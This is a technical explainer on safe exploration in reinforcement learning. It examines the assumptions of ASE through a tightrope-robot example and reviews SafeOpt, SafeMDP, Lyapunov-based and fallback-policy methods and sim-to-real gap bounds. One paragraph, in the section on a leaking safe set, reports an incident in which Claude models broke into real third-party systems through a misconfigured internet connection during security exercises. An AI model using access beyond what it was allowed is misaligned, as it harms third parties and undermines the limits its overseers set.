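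Unlike ASE's agent, which knows which states are bad and learns the transition probabilities, the rover knows the transition probabilities and learns which states are bad. It measures a safety score where it is and predicts the score nearby. Shinde and colleagues present random transitions as a gap in earlier safe exploration methods, but their survey of those methods omits ASE, which had handled random transitions with unknown probabilities five years earlier. They go further towards practice than ASE, with a version for continuous states and demonstrations on a robot arm that handles unfamiliar objects.

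*ActSafe* (2025) combines optimism and pessimism as ASE does, but it doesn't require a finite set of states. The agent learns a probabilistic model of the system and plans with optimism about the unknown dynamics and pessimism about the safety constraints. ASE uses optimism to choose its goal path and pessimism to build its certified set.

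## What happens when an assumption is false?

The theorem for Analogous Safe-state Exploration (ASE) makes eight assumptions about the world. The safety proof depends on five of them, and if one of those is false, the robot can fall. The other three matter only for performance.

| Assumption | Promise at stake | What can happen if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| The agent knows in advance which state-action pairs are dangerous | Safety | It takes a harmful action that nobody listed |
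| States are finite and the transition probabilities never change | Safety | It relies on data that no longer apply |
| The initial safe set is harmless and closed | Safety | It leaves the set while practising |
| α and Δ are correct | Safety | It certifies an untried action that can end in disaster |
| τ is correct | Safety | It overlooks a rare outcome |
| The agent can travel between any two states of the full safe set | Performance | It can't reach some safe states |
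| That travel takes a polynomial number of steps | Performance | It learns far too slowly |
| Return paths resemble something already certified | Performance | It never reaches the goal |

### Dangers that nobody listed

Roderick and colleagues assume that the agent knows the rewards, and therefore the dangers, in advance. They call this "a reasonable assumption" when engineers write the reward function, and they cite earlier theoretical work that also makes it.

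The assumption is reasonable for a fall, because any engineer can write down that hitting the ground is bad. But suppose that a hard bounce on the high rope sometimes shakes a bolt loose over a busy street, and the engineer gave bouncing a reward of 0. ASE can then certify the bounce as safe. The algorithm takes only states and actions as input and never observes a reward, so it would not learn from the harm and the robot would keep bouncing. The opposite mistake, marking a harmless action as dangerous, can only reduce the reward the robot earns.

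### Ropes that change

Roderick and colleagues include a fixed, finite set of states and fixed probabilities in the definition of the problem, without defending them separately, and leave continuous states to future work. A real rope is continuous, so the designer has to divide it into cells, perhaps ten centimetres long. If a long step is harmless from most of a cell but fatal from its last centimetre, a learner that has mostly practised from elsewhere in the cell can wrongly conclude that the step is safe.

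Ropes also fray, so an action's outcomes can change over time. ASE gives old and recent tries equal weight, and it stops recording outcomes for a state-action pair after m tries. The procedure that updates the certified set only adds to it, so ASE never withdraws a certificate. This is correct if the assumptions hold, because a certificate that was right once stays right.

Suppose the robot has practised a step 64,000 times without a fall, as in the earlier example with nine states, and has certified the matching step on the real rope. Then both ropes fray, and one step in ten ends in a fall. If the robot is still practising, it starts falling onto the mat. The step on the real rope stays certified. The robot's plan may not change for a while either, because its optimistic model can still shift about 2.5% of probability away from the worst outcome. The robot would have to fall onto the mat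 nearly 2,000 times before the model had to give any probability to a fall from the real rope.

### A safe set that leaks

Roderick and colleagues defend the initial safe set by pointing out that no algorithm can guarantee anything about its first step without prior knowledge, and that other work on safe learning assumes such a set too. This shows that the agent needs correct knowledge at the start, but not that a designer has it. To write down a closed set, the designer must know every possible outcome of every action in it, and ASE needs 64,000 tries to learn this for a single state-action pair.

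The grid world's designer knew that moves can slip sideways, so the initial safe set excluded any move that could slip off the starting island. A designer who didn't know this would probably have allowed walking along the shore, where each step would have had a 30% chance of ending in a dangerous cell.

The agent cannot easily discover this error, because ASE's planner excludes every model in which an action from the initial safe set leads outside it, regardless of the data. If the robot ends up outside the certified set, every available action scores minus infinity in the plans for exploring and switching, so those plans cannot rank the actions.

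Anthropic described a similar leak in September 2026 in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. The prompts for four security exercises stated that its Claude models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and the models broke into real third-party systems. The incidents illustrate how a region that people have declared safe may not be closed, but they don't test the theorem, because nobody was running ASE.

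### A disaster rarer than τ

Roderick and colleagues defend τ by noting that every finite MDP has a smallest non-zero transition probability. This gives the designer little help, because that probability may be one in a trillion. They also argue that the agent needs τ to work out which outcomes are possible. It does need some such knowledge, but Shi and colleagues' list of possible next states would also be enough.

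A τ that is too small only adds practice, but one that is too large can be fatal. Take the case with 100 states, an exact analogy between the ropes and τ = 0.1, where ASE needs 66,500 practice steps to certify a step. Suppose each step, on either rope, actually has a one-in-a-million chance of ending in a fall. The analogy is still exact, so τ is the only false assumption.

1. The chance that 66,500 practice steps include no fall is 0.999999⁶⁶⁵⁰⁰, or about 94%.
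2. In that case the estimated probability of a fall is exactly 0 and the interval is narrower than τ/2. ASE concludes that a fall is impossible and certifies the step.
3. If the robot then takes that step a million times on the real rope, the chance of at least one fall is 1 − 0.999999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

In the other 6% of cases, the robot falls onto the mat during practice and ASE refuses to certify the step.

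The interval allows probabilities up to 2.5%, which correctly includes the true value of 0.0001%, so δ does not cover this failure. Making the intervals a million times less likely to fail would raise the number of practice steps to 77,600, and the fall would still not occur in them 93% of the time.

With τ set correctly to one in a million, the robot would need about 6.65 × 10¹⁴ practice steps, or 21 million years at one step per second. If it practiced only until it had seen every possible outcome at least once, it would need about 18 million steps, or seven months.

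A designer who will use the robot for only a limited time does not need τ. If 60 million practice steps pass without a fall, then with 95% confidence the risk per step is below five in 100 million, which keeps the risk over a million uses below 5%. This takes nearly two years of practice, and the guarantee is weaker than ASE's, which has no time limit. It also requires an almost perfect analogy, because a difference of one in a million between the ropes would be 20 times the bound on the risk per step.

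### Wind on the real rope

Roderick and colleagues defend α and Δ by arguing that earlier methods also needed prior knowledge, in the form of smoothness assumptions. They note that a non-zero Δ could capture small differences between the ropes, but don't say how a designer would find its value.

Suppose the practice rope is in a sports hall and the designer declares Δ = 0, but the wind outside throws the robot off the real rope on one step in ten. The assumption τ = 0.1 is still true, but the true distance between the ropes is 0.2, because the probability of a fall is 0.1 higher on the real rope and the total probability of the other outcomes is 0.1 lower. The robot practises without a fall, certifies the whole crossing and sets out. It survives a 20-step crossing with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12%.

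No amount of practice could have prevented this, because the hall is the same whether or not there is wind outside. As in the Heaven or Hell problem, only correct information from outside can help. If the designer had declared Δ = 0.2, the robot would have stayed off the rope, because 0.2 exceeds τ/2 = 0.05, the limit for certifying a step.

After it sets out, the robot might get a warning that the analogy is false, if the rope sways in ways that don't immediately throw it off. ASE would make little use of that warning because it uses whichever confidence interval is narrowest for each state-action pair. With Δ = 0 and 66,500 practice tries, it ignores the robot's own experience of a step on the real rope until the robot has taken that step more than 66,500 times. ASE also lacks a simple test that would compare the practice data with the real data and reject the analogy if they differed by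 more than their intervals and Δ allow.

Some errors in Δ are harmless. If the wind only slows the robot down, so that a step fails to move it 14% of the time instead of 10%, the true distance is 0.08. That is below τ, so both ropes must have the same possible outcomes, and every certificate based on Δ = 0 is still correct. The robot's plan will be slightly off, but the robot won't fall. For safety, the designer mainly has to know whether the real rope allows any outcome that is impossible on the practice rope. That is easier to determine than an L1 distance, though the designer might overlook something like wind.

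A bad match from the map α is dangerous only if Δ understates how bad it is. If Δ is large enough, the inequality still holds and the match is merely useless.

### Safe but stuck

The assumption that the robot can travel between any two states of the full safe set is barely restrictive. By definition, the robot can get home from every pair in that set, so the assumption can fail only if the robot can't reach some part of the set from home. Roderick and colleagues correctly argue that only trajectories from the initial state matter. The designer can delete the unreachable part, and the remaining set satisfies the assumption. The safe-optimal policy starts at home, so it never visits the deleted part.

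The *initial* safe set must also be connected, and a mistake about this does have consequences. If the set includes a lower yard that the robot can jump down into but not climb out of, the robot may go there to practise and, though unhurt, never get back to the ropes.

The assumption about return paths is much stronger. For any safe set that contains the initial one, every truly safe pair at the set's edge must have a route back on which each step outside the set has a match inside it, with Δ at most τ/4. Roderick and colleagues concede that this "might seem like a stringent assumption", but argue that they need it to guarantee near-optimal behaviour, because the safe-optimal policy is unknown and the agent may have to certify everything that policy could visit. Earlier methods did not need the assumption because they did not guarantee near-optimal behaviour.

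Suppose the real rope has a metal joint at its midpoint that is safe to step over, and the practice rope has none. The robot certifies the first half of the real rope. ASE then finds nothing it can practise to learn whether stepping over the joint is safe, so it rules that step out permanently, even if the robot later finds a similar joint on a low rope. With no other way across, the robot stays on the near side forever and falls short of the safe-optimal policy at every time step.

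The robot must be able to certify a whole route. For that, it would be enough if the matches existed in some order in which the robot could enlarge its safe set, but ASE requires them at every stage because it rules pairs out permanently.

### How long does a random walk take?

The theorem's limit on mistakes also assumes that H_com, the travel time within which the agent has at least an even chance of arriving, is polynomial in the numbers of states and actions. Roderick and colleagues say that only "contrived examples" violate this assumption. Their example is a line on which every action moves the agent one place forward or back with equal probability, and they state that the number of steps needed to reach a place n places away is exponential in n.

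On a finite line it takes only about n² steps. Number the places from 0 to n, and let the agent always step forward from place 0. Let h_k be the expected number of steps it takes to get from place k to place k + 1, so h₀ = 1. From any later place, the agent takes one step. Half the time it has arrived. The other half it is at k − 1, and has to get back to k and then on to k + 1. So

h_k = 1 + ½(h_{k−1} + h_k), which gives h_k = h_{k−1} + 2.

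The values are 1, 3, 5 and so on, and the first n odd numbers add up to n², so a journey of n places takes n² steps on average, or 400 steps for 20 places. By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative quantity exceeds twice its average with probability at most one half, so the agent arrives within 2n² steps with probability at least one half. The 50/50 walk therefore satisfies the assumption, with H_com = 2n².

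The exponential case needs a walk that is biased backwards. If the agent moves forward with probability ¼ and back with probability ¾, the same argument gives

h_k = 1 + ¾(h_{k−1} + h_k), which gives h_k = 4 + 3h_{k−1}.

The values are now 1, 7, 25, 79 and so on, roughly tripling each time, so moving 20 places takes about 5.2 billion steps. With the probabilities reversed, moving n places takes fewer than 2n steps, as Roderick and colleagues say.

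The assumption is weaker than suggested, and a 50/50 walk doesn't break it. But a walk with a backward bias does, and such a bias is fairly realistic. For example, a robot climbing an icy slope may slide back more often than it gains ground.

Even for a 50/50 walk, the theorem's limit on mistakes grows quickly with the length of the line. When the term that depends on travel times sets the required accuracy, the limit grows with the fifth power of H. Doubling the length of the line quadruples the travel time, which raises the limit about a thousandfold.

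### Where could Δ come from?

Engineers sometimes know Δ from the physics, as the programmers of the platform game did. On a real rope, the designer could make wind part of the state, so that the analogy covers only steps taken in calm air. The designer would still have to anticipate everything else that might differ, such as ice or birds.

Measuring Δ directly is circular, because it requires trying the pair that the robot is not yet allowed to try. A designer could avoid this by hanging a net under the first few metres of the real rope and comparing steps there with practice steps. But even if the observed frequencies matched exactly, the bound on Δ would be the sum of the two estimates' margins of error. In the example with nine states, showing that Δ is at most 0.025 would take about 257,000 tries, or three days, for each step on each rope. The designer would still have to assume that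 the middle of the rope, where there is more wind and no net, behaves like the first few metres.

A simulator can supply trials without risk, but its designer must then bound the *sim-to-real gap*, the difference between the simulator and the real system. In *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022) measured this gap on hardware. They drew states and commands at random, ran each on the real machine and in a simple model, and recorded the largest discrepancy. Using 300 samples gives 95% confidence that at least 99% of further draws will stay within that discrepancy (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). They then checked their controller in simulation against disturbances of that size, and it steered a four-legged robot past obstacles without further tuning.

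The method needs independent samples from the real machine, so it can't be applied to states too dangerous to visit. The largest discrepancy in a sample may also be well below the true worst case. For the tightrope robot, the remaining 1% of draws could be the ones where it falls.

Other methods compare a simple mathematical model with a detailed simulator, which researchers can sample anywhere. *Towards Mitigating Sim2Real Gaps* (2024) bounds the gap between the two separately for every state and command. The bound carries over to a real machine only if the simulator closely resembles reality, and the method also assumes that the simulator is deterministic. In *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026), Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap, from the same group, tested a controller for a small wheeled robot that relied on the earlier bound. They ran it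 1,000 times from the same starting point in a simulator with random noise, which violates the deterministic assumption, and the robot hit an obstacle in 44 runs.

The new bound allows for randomness, and a controller based on it had no collisions in 1,000 runs. It assumes limits on the variance of the outcomes and on how fast they change from state to state, both of which the researchers estimated from data. The resulting guarantee, of about 96%, covers only the average trajectory. If a robot on a rope falls to the left half the time and to the right the other half, its average position is on the rope, so a guarantee about the average doesn't show that the robot is safe. A bound on the average next state also doesn't limit Δ, which compares whole distributions.

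The earlier methods require the designer to choose a formula for the gap, and a poor choice makes the bound too cautious. *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function* (2025) instead uses a neural network to learn the shape of the gap. The network still learns from a simulator that the researchers can query freely, so, like the earlier methods, it misses effects that the simulator leaves out, such as wind.

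Another approach is to train in many simulators at once. *SPiDR* (2025) randomly varies the simulator's settings and adds a penalty to the cost wherever the resulting versions disagree. Its theorem states that a policy that meets the cost limit with the penalty included will also meet it in the real environment. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, point out that this guarantee is relative to the assumed range of simulators. If none of the versions has wind, they will all predict that the rope is safe, so the method will add no penalty.

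Tangri and Calliess's own method, Dejavu, needs no bound on the gap between the simulator and reality. They train a new policy in a simulator but test it only on real data from a safe older policy. Suppose the old policy takes a long step 10% of the time and the new one would take it 20%. Each long step in the data then doubles the weight of the costs that follow it, and each step that isn't long multiplies their weight by 0.8/0.9. On average, the weighted costs equal what the new policy would have incurred. Dejavu deploys the new policy only when an upper confidence bound on this cost is below the limit. A bad simulator therefore wastes data but does not weaken the guarantee.

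The guarantee also covers an unlimited series of updates, because each test gets a share of a fixed failure allowance and the shares never add up to more than the total. In the experiments, the chance that *any* deployed policy would ever break the limit was at most 10%, including 2.5 points for the risk that the first policy was already unsafe. Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu in 20 runs on each of three benchmarks, using deliberately optimistic simulators and another simulation in place of the real world. Dejavu stayed within its allowance every time.

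Dejavu assumes that the weights stay below a known maximum. It cuts off any that exceed this maximum, which makes the new policy look safer than it is. This failure can be detected, because the average weight should be exactly 1 and falls below 1 when weights are cut off. ASE has no such check on Δ. Dejavu also assumes that runs are independent and that the real environment doesn't change. It limits only the expected cost, so a policy that passes may still cause an occasional disaster.

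The old policy must also sometimes take every action that the new one would, because an action's weight is divided by the old policy's probability of taking it. If the old policy never leaves the practice rope, that probability is zero for a step onto the high rope, and the weight is undefined. Dejavu could help a robot that already crosses the high rope to cross it faster, but it could not certify the first crossing.

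## How is the same idea used for continuous systems?

A real rope has infinitely many positions, and a robot can take a step of any length. It will almost never take exactly the same step twice, so it can't count outcomes as Analogous Safe-state Exploration (ASE) does. Researchers who work on continuous systems usually replace both the counts and the analogy with a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that predicts an unknown function from data and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction.

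### A kernel in place of an analogy

Suppose the robot is looking for a good step length. Let f(x) be a score for how steadily it walks with steps of length x. The robot can measure this score, with some noise. The designer supplies a *kernel* k(x, x′), a function that sets how strongly the values of f at two points should agree. A common choice is e^(−(x−x′)²/(2ℓ²)), which is 1 when the points coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart, more slowly when the *lengthscale* ℓ is larger.

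After n noisy measurements y, the prediction and its variance at any point x are

μₙ(x) = kₙ(x)ᵀ(Kₙ + s²I)⁻¹y

σₙ²(x) = k(x, x) − kₙ(x)ᵀ(Kₙ + s²I)⁻¹kₙ(x).

Here kₙ(x) lists the kernel values between x and the measured points, Kₙ is the table of kernel values among the measured points, I is the identity matrix and s² is the variance of the noise. If the designer already has a rough model, the Gaussian process learns only the difference from it. The predicted variance doesn't depend on the measured values y, so the robot can calculate how much it would learn from a trial before running it.

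With a single measurement, the variance is 1 − k(x, x₁)²/(1 + s²). For ℓ = 0.4 metres and s² = 0.01, the standard deviation σ is 1 everywhere before the measurement. Afterwards it is 0.10 at the measured step length, 0.48 for a step 0.2 metres longer and 0.99 for a step 0.8 metres longer. The kernel thus plays the role of α and Δ, because it determines how much a measurement at one point reduces the uncertainty at another, for every pair of points. ASE takes its interval from whichever single practice pair is best, whereas a Gaussian process combines all the measurements.

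A safe explorer needs some link of this kind. In *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, Yang, Zheng and Li (2026) consider an agent that already has the largest safe region its model allows. They prove that the agent can enlarge this region only if data from inside the region can improve the model outside it, which requires an assumption about continuity.

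### An interval that holds at all times

To turn σₙ into a guarantee, theorists assume that f is not too irregular for the kernel. They measure this with the *RKHS norm*, which is small for functions that vary gently by the kernel's standards and large for jagged ones. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use a theorem that Chowdhury and Gopalan proved in 2017. For a function with one output and Gaussian noise, it reads as follows. If the RKHS norm of f is at most B, then with probability at least 1−δ,

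|f(x) − μₙ(x)| ≤ βₙσₙ(x) for every point x and every n, where βₙ = B + √(2(γₙ + 1 + ln(1/δ))).

The *information gain* γₙ is the most that n measurements can reveal about f. With B = 2, γₙ = 5 and δ = 0.05, βₙ is about 6.2. Lowering δ to one in a million raises βₙ only to 8.3, while keeping δ at 0.05 and raising B to 5 gives 9.2. Like ASE's guarantee, this one covers an endless run. It holds only if the norm is at most B, and it is far from obvious how anyone would know B.

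The robot certifies a step length as safe to try if its *lower confidence bound*, lₙ(x) = μₙ(x) − βₙσₙ(x), is above the safety threshold. In the example, after a single measurement, the confidence interval for a step 0.2 metres longer is still about ±3.0, so the robot usually needs many measurements before it can certify a new step length.

### SafeOpt, step by step

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, the algorithm that most later work starts from. SafeOpt searches for the point with the highest score and tries only points that its estimates place at or above a threshold h. The designer supplies the kernel, B, at least one point known to be safe, and a *Lipschitz constant* L, which is an upper limit on how fast f can change with distance. Each round has five steps.

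1. The algorithm updates the lower bound l(x) and the upper bound u(x) at every point, and never lets an interval grow wider than it was before.
2. It adds a point x′ to the safe set if some safe point x has l(x) − L·|x − x′| ≥ h.
3. It finds the *expanders*, the safe points where a good result could enlarge the safe set. A point x is an expander if u(x) − L·|x − x′| ≥ h for some x′ outside the set.
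4. It finds the *maximisers*, the safe points that could still be the best. Their upper bound is at least as high as the highest lower bound in the safe set.
5. It measures the expander or maximiser with the widest interval.

Suppose the robot has measured steps of 0.5 metres, and the lower bound there is 0.6 above the threshold. With L = 2 per metre, the score can't fall below the threshold within 0.6/2 = 0.3 metres, so every step length from 0.2 to 0.8 metres is safe. If the upper bound is 0.9 above the threshold, a measurement at that upper bound could certify steps up to 0.95 metres, so the point is also an expander. If the robot then tries 0.8 metres and obtains a lower bound 0.2 above the threshold, the safe range grows by only 0.1 metres, to 0.9. The gains shrink as the robot gets close to the real edge of the safe region.

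Step 2 can be rearranged to look much like ASE. A new point x′ passes if βσ(x) + L·|x − x′| is no larger than the safety margin μ(x) − h. The first term is the error in the practice data, like ASE's w, and the second allows for the difference between the two situations, like Δ. SafeOpt needs no minimum transition probability τ because its score is graded, so a step length that is nearly dangerous already scores low. A robot that only records whether it fell doesn't get this warning. There is also no usable L if the score drops abruptly, as it might where the rope turns to ice.

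If the assumptions hold, then with probability at least 1−δ SafeOpt never tries a point below the threshold, and it converges to the best point it can reach safely. For example, a robot that starts with very short steps will never discover long ones if medium steps are unsteady, even if long steps are steady. Sui and colleagues tested the algorithm on synthetic data, film recommendations and therapeutic stimulation of the spinal cord.

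### Getting there and back

SafeOpt can go straight to any certified point, which is fine for settings on a machine, but a rover on Mars has to drive there and get out again. SafeMDP, which Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause introduced in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016), therefore also requires returnability, as ASE does, meaning that the agent must be able to reach a new state through safe states and get back to its current safe set.

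In SafeMDP the agent knows exactly where each action leads and learns only which states are safe. Wachi, Sui, Yue and Ono (2018), in *Safe Exploration and Optimization of Constrained MDPs using Gaussian Processes*, keep that setting but direct exploration towards reward. Their agent models the reward with a second Gaussian process and prioritises states that would improve its knowledge of the total reward it can achieve. A later paper by Wachi and Sui belongs to the same family of methods. Capone, Cosner and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration*, describe these methods as using a lower confidence bound to keep actions safe and an upper confidence bound on the reward to drive exploration.

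The methods differ most in what the agent knows about transitions:

| Method | Transitions | What the agent learns |
|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt (2015) | None, since it can try any certified point | The score, which also defines safety |
| SafeMDP (2016) | Known and deterministic | Which states are safe |
| Wachi and colleagues (2018) | Known and deterministic | Which states are safe, and the reward |
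| Berkenkamp and colleagues (2017) | Deterministic, known only roughly | The dynamics |
| ASE (2021) | Random and unknown | The transition probabilities |

ASE's agent knows in advance which states are bad, while the first three agents have to find out. But none of the four older methods covers a long step that goes well 97% of the time and unbalances the robot the other 3%.

Shinde and colleagues simulated a ground robot in eight landscapes with craters. Each move reached the intended cell only 35% of the time and otherwise ended in a neighbouring diagonal cell. A goal-directed successor to SafeMDP that ignores this randomness entered an unsafe state in 65% of runs, even though it could check each intended state and replan. Shinde and colleagues' own method had no violations and always reached the goal.

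Their method for continuous states is less strict, because it drops the requirement of a guaranteed return and uses the Gaussian process's bounds directly instead of a Lipschitz constant. In 425 runs it entered an unsafe state 6.8% of the time, compared with 49.8% for the successor to SafeMDP. Shinde and colleagues also tried lowering β by 1% whenever the robot got stuck, down to a floor of 1.45, well below the 6.2 in the example above. The robot then reached its goal in 88% of runs instead of 70%, but violations rose to 9.9%.

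### Regions the system cannot leave

For a system that is always moving, such as a pole balanced on a cart, staying near a balance point is a more natural goal than returning to a set of safe states. Engineers prove that the system stays near that point by using a *Lyapunov function*, V(x), which is zero at the balance point and positive elsewhere. If V falls at every step from anywhere in the region V(x) ≤ c, the system cannot leave that region.

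*Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Turchetta, Schoellig and Krause, 2017) combines this test with a Gaussian process model of the dynamics. The agent certifies a region if V falls for every next state inside the confidence interval. Suppose x is the pole's distance from upright, and the model predicts that each step multiplies it by 0.8. Where the uncertainty is ±0.1x, the worst case is 0.9x, so the pole still moves closer to upright. Further out, where the uncertainty is ±0.3x, the worst case is 1.1x and the test fails. The agent collects data near the edge of the certified region, the uncertainty just outside shrinks to perhaps ±0.15x, and the region grows. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) notes two practical drawbacks: the method requires resetting the system at every time step, and the computation needs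 a grid over the state space.

Tonini, Rastegarpour and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning*, use a similar test without the grid. They assume a known linear model of the process and learn only the remainder with a Gaussian process. At each step, among the inputs that make V fall even in the worst case, their controller picks the one closest to what an ordinary linear controller would choose. They simulated three connected water tanks whose levels had to stay between 45% and 87%. One level dipped to 44.8% without the safety test, but no level left the allowed range in about 2,000 seconds with it.

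The program they ran differs from the one in their theorem. The theorem covers only states in which some input passes the test, while the program can relax the test, at a penalty, when no input passes. The theorem also assumes that the intervals contain the true values. In a simpler test system with two state variables, intervals that should have covered 95% of test points covered 34% with the most common kernel and 74.5% with a rougher one. During a run on that system, coverage was 37% after 700 data points and reached 100% at 1,000. There were no violations in that run, so something other than accurate intervals must have kept the agent safe early on, most likely the linear controller.

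Exact Gaussian processes are also slow. For the tanks, the exact model with 200 data points took about 66 seconds, but the controller has to act every second. A *sparse* approximation, which summarises the data with a few dozen points, took about 0.03 seconds and covered 94% of the tank test points. On the simpler system, the same approximation with 20 to 40 points covered 5% to 15%.

### Falling back on an old policy

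The two methods from 2026 with hardware tests both allow random transitions, but they assume that the next state is an unknown function of the current state and action, plus Gaussian noise of the same size everywhere. This noise can push the system to any state with some tiny probability, so no action would meet ASE's zero-risk criterion. Both methods instead limit the *expected* cost per episode, which can still allow rare disasters.

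Wendl and colleagues' algorithm, SOOPER, starts with a cautious old policy, obtained from a simulator or recorded data, that keeps the expected cost below a limit d. A new policy chooses the actions. Before each action, the algorithm adds the cost so far to a pessimistic forecast of the cost of taking that action and then following the old policy. If the sum reaches d, the old policy takes over. For example, if d is 10 and the cost so far is 6, the new policy's action goes ahead with a forecast of 3 but not with a forecast of 5. Since the forecast already includes a switch to the old policy at the next step, the agent can always switch and keep the expected cost within the limit.

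The new policy trains inside the learned model, where an episode ends when the old policy would take over. At that point the new policy receives only a pessimistic estimate of the reward the old policy would collect, so it learns to avoid the takeover when it can safely do better. A bonus for uncertain states makes it explore.

The theorem assumes that the designer knows B and the Lipschitz constants of the dynamics, reward and cost, and that the old policy is safe in every model consistent with prior knowledge. Then, with probability at least 1−δ, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode. Total regret over N episodes grows roughly as √N times a power of the information gain. Earlier methods in this family, such as ActSafe, guaranteed reward only for the final policy, so they could perform arbitrarily badly while learning.

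The pessimistic forecast is what makes the theorem hard to use as it stands. It adds a surcharge for uncertainty at every step, equal to σₙ times

C̄ · (γ/(1−γ)) · (1 + √d_S) · β/σ,

where σ is the size of the noise, d_S is the number of state coordinates and C̄ is the larger of the maximum cost per step and the maximum kernel value. With C̄ = 1, γ = 0.99, four coordinates, β = 6 and σ = 0.1, the factor is 17,820. For the surcharges over an episode to stay below a limit of 10, the uncertainty has to average less than about six millionths. With noise of 0.1, that takes over 300 million measurements near each point, or two months at 60 measurements per second. Until then the old policy would do all the driving.

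Wendl and colleagues' program replaces the theorem's Gaussian process with an *ensemble*, a group of neural networks trained on the same task, and measures uncertainty by the spread of their predictions. No one has proved that this spread bounds the error. The program also learns the reward and cost functions, which the theorem assumes are known.

In practice, it stayed within the cost limit on all five simulated tasks where the dynamics differed from those the old policy had trained on. On hardware, it drove a remote-controlled race car to a goal behind three tyres, sending 60 commands per second and starting from a policy trained in a simulator. Over five training runs, the average cost stayed within the limit, and the final policy earned about twice the old one's reward. These results are good evidence that the fallback is useful but little evidence about the theorem, because the car cannot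 have used margins nearly as wide as the proof requires.

### A policy that is safe in every sampled model

Vignola and colleagues check each policy in many possible models of the system instead of adding a penalty. Before learning starts, their algorithm, SBSRL, draws M random functions from the Gaussian process, each a complete guess at how the system moves. In each episode it does the following.

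1. It trims every guess so that it lies within the latest confidence intervals.
2. It looks for the policy with the highest expected reward whose expected cost is below the limit, with a little to spare, in *all* M guesses.
3. It also requires this policy to pass through states that are uncertain enough to be informative. If the best policy already does so, this requirement changes nothing.
4. It runs the policy, adds the data and repeats. When no safe policy is informative enough, it stops exploring and returns the best safe policy.

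The proof needs at least one guess to be within a small distance ζ of the truth at every point. A policy that is safe in all the guesses is then also safe in reality, up to a correction that the "little to spare" covers. The assumptions are again a known B and a known kernel, and at least one policy that is safe, by a margin, in every model the prior knowledge allows. With probability at least 1−2δ, every policy the agent runs then meets the cost limit. After a finite number of episodes, the agent ends up within ε of the best policy it can reach by gradual changes without passing through unsafe policies.

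How many guesses does it take to get one that close? The bound is

M ≥ ln(δ) / ln(1 − e^(−d_x(B²/2 + φ(ζ)))),

where d_x is the number of state coordinates and φ(ζ) is a number that grows as ζ shrinks. Even if φ were zero, four coordinates, B = 2 and δ = 0.05 would require about 8,900 guesses. With B = 5 the figure is about 1.6 × 10²². And φ is far from zero, since ζ has to be tiny: for episodes of 100 steps with costs of at most 1, noise of 0.1 and a safety margin of 5, ζ must be below 0.000025.

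Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that this worst-case number can be large but report that far fewer guesses were enough in their experiments. They tested the algorithm with Gaussian processes on two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and swinging up a pole on a cart. It met the cost limit at every stage in all five runs of each task. A version that checked safety only in the average model broke the limit on both tasks, so checking several models evidently matters, even when there are too few for the proof to apply.

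The hardware experiment used the same kind of race car, with an ensemble of neural networks in place of the sampled functions. The starting policy came from recorded real drives. The cost was the kinetic energy that the car lost in collisions, so "safe" meant that it didn't hit the tyres too hard on average. In three runs, which are too few to establish much, the car improved on the starting policy and kept within the limit, while a version that used only the ensemble's average had higher costs.

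Both algorithms also work in episodes, so someone has to return the car to the start after each one. ASE's agent runs without resets. Both papers list learning without resets as a problem to solve, along with providing guarantees for individual states instead of average cost.

### Repeating each control many times

*Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli, 2025) requires neither a starting model nor Gaussian noise of constant size. Its example is a drone in turbulence that is stronger in some places than others. The agent has a family of *controls*, each a full plan for steering the system, described by a few numbers. One control must be known to be safe, and one must be known to end where somebody can reset the system.

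The agent runs a control Q times and estimates the distribution of final positions. It uses this distribution to estimate the probability of being in the safe region and the probability of ending where a reset is possible. A kernel extends both estimates to similar controls. The agent then follows the SafeOpt scheme, with a probability as the score, and chooses the most uncertain control whose lower confidence bounds on both probabilities are high enough.

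If the dynamics are smooth enough and the designer knows upper bounds on the RKHS norms, then with high probability every control the agent tries meets the chosen limits. But the limit applies to each moment separately, so a 10% limit would allow every run to leave the safe region, each for a different tenth of the time.

The theorem also requires many runs of each control. For smooth systems, N rounds of learning need about N³ runs per control, ignoring constants and logarithms, so 1,000 rounds would need a billion. A more exact form of the condition reduces this to about 250,000 for four state coordinates, two control parameters and a smoothness of 7. In the simulation, Brogat-Motte and colleagues carried out 1,000 rounds with estimates based on 200 runs, and the whole experiment took less than 32 minutes on standard hardware.

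In the simulation, the safety limits also made the agent's predictions much less accurate. With a 10% limit on the probability of leaving the safe region and of missing the reset area, the mean squared error of the predicted safety probabilities was 0.70 over 1,000 predictions, on a scale from 0 to 1. Without any limits it was 0.0023. The limited agent had explored only a small part of the possible controls and probably predicted safety probabilities close to zero for the rest, which would at least underestimate safety rather than overestimate it.

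### Exploring when no action is certified

All of these methods rely on a safe fallback. Capone and colleagues' method does not, and its dynamics model can start from zero. The designer instead supplies a *control barrier function* h(x), which is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. In their cruise-control example, h is the distance to the car ahead minus 1.8 times the speed, so a car at 20 metres per second must keep at least 36 metres away. The system stays safe if h never falls faster than a limit that becomes stricter near the edge.

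At each moment the controller computes a lower confidence bound on how h will change under each possible input. If any inputs pass the test under this bound, it uses the one closest to what the driver wanted. If none passes, it acts without a certificate, which ASE never does. It very briefly applies the input with the highest *upper* confidence bound, measures what happened and updates the model.

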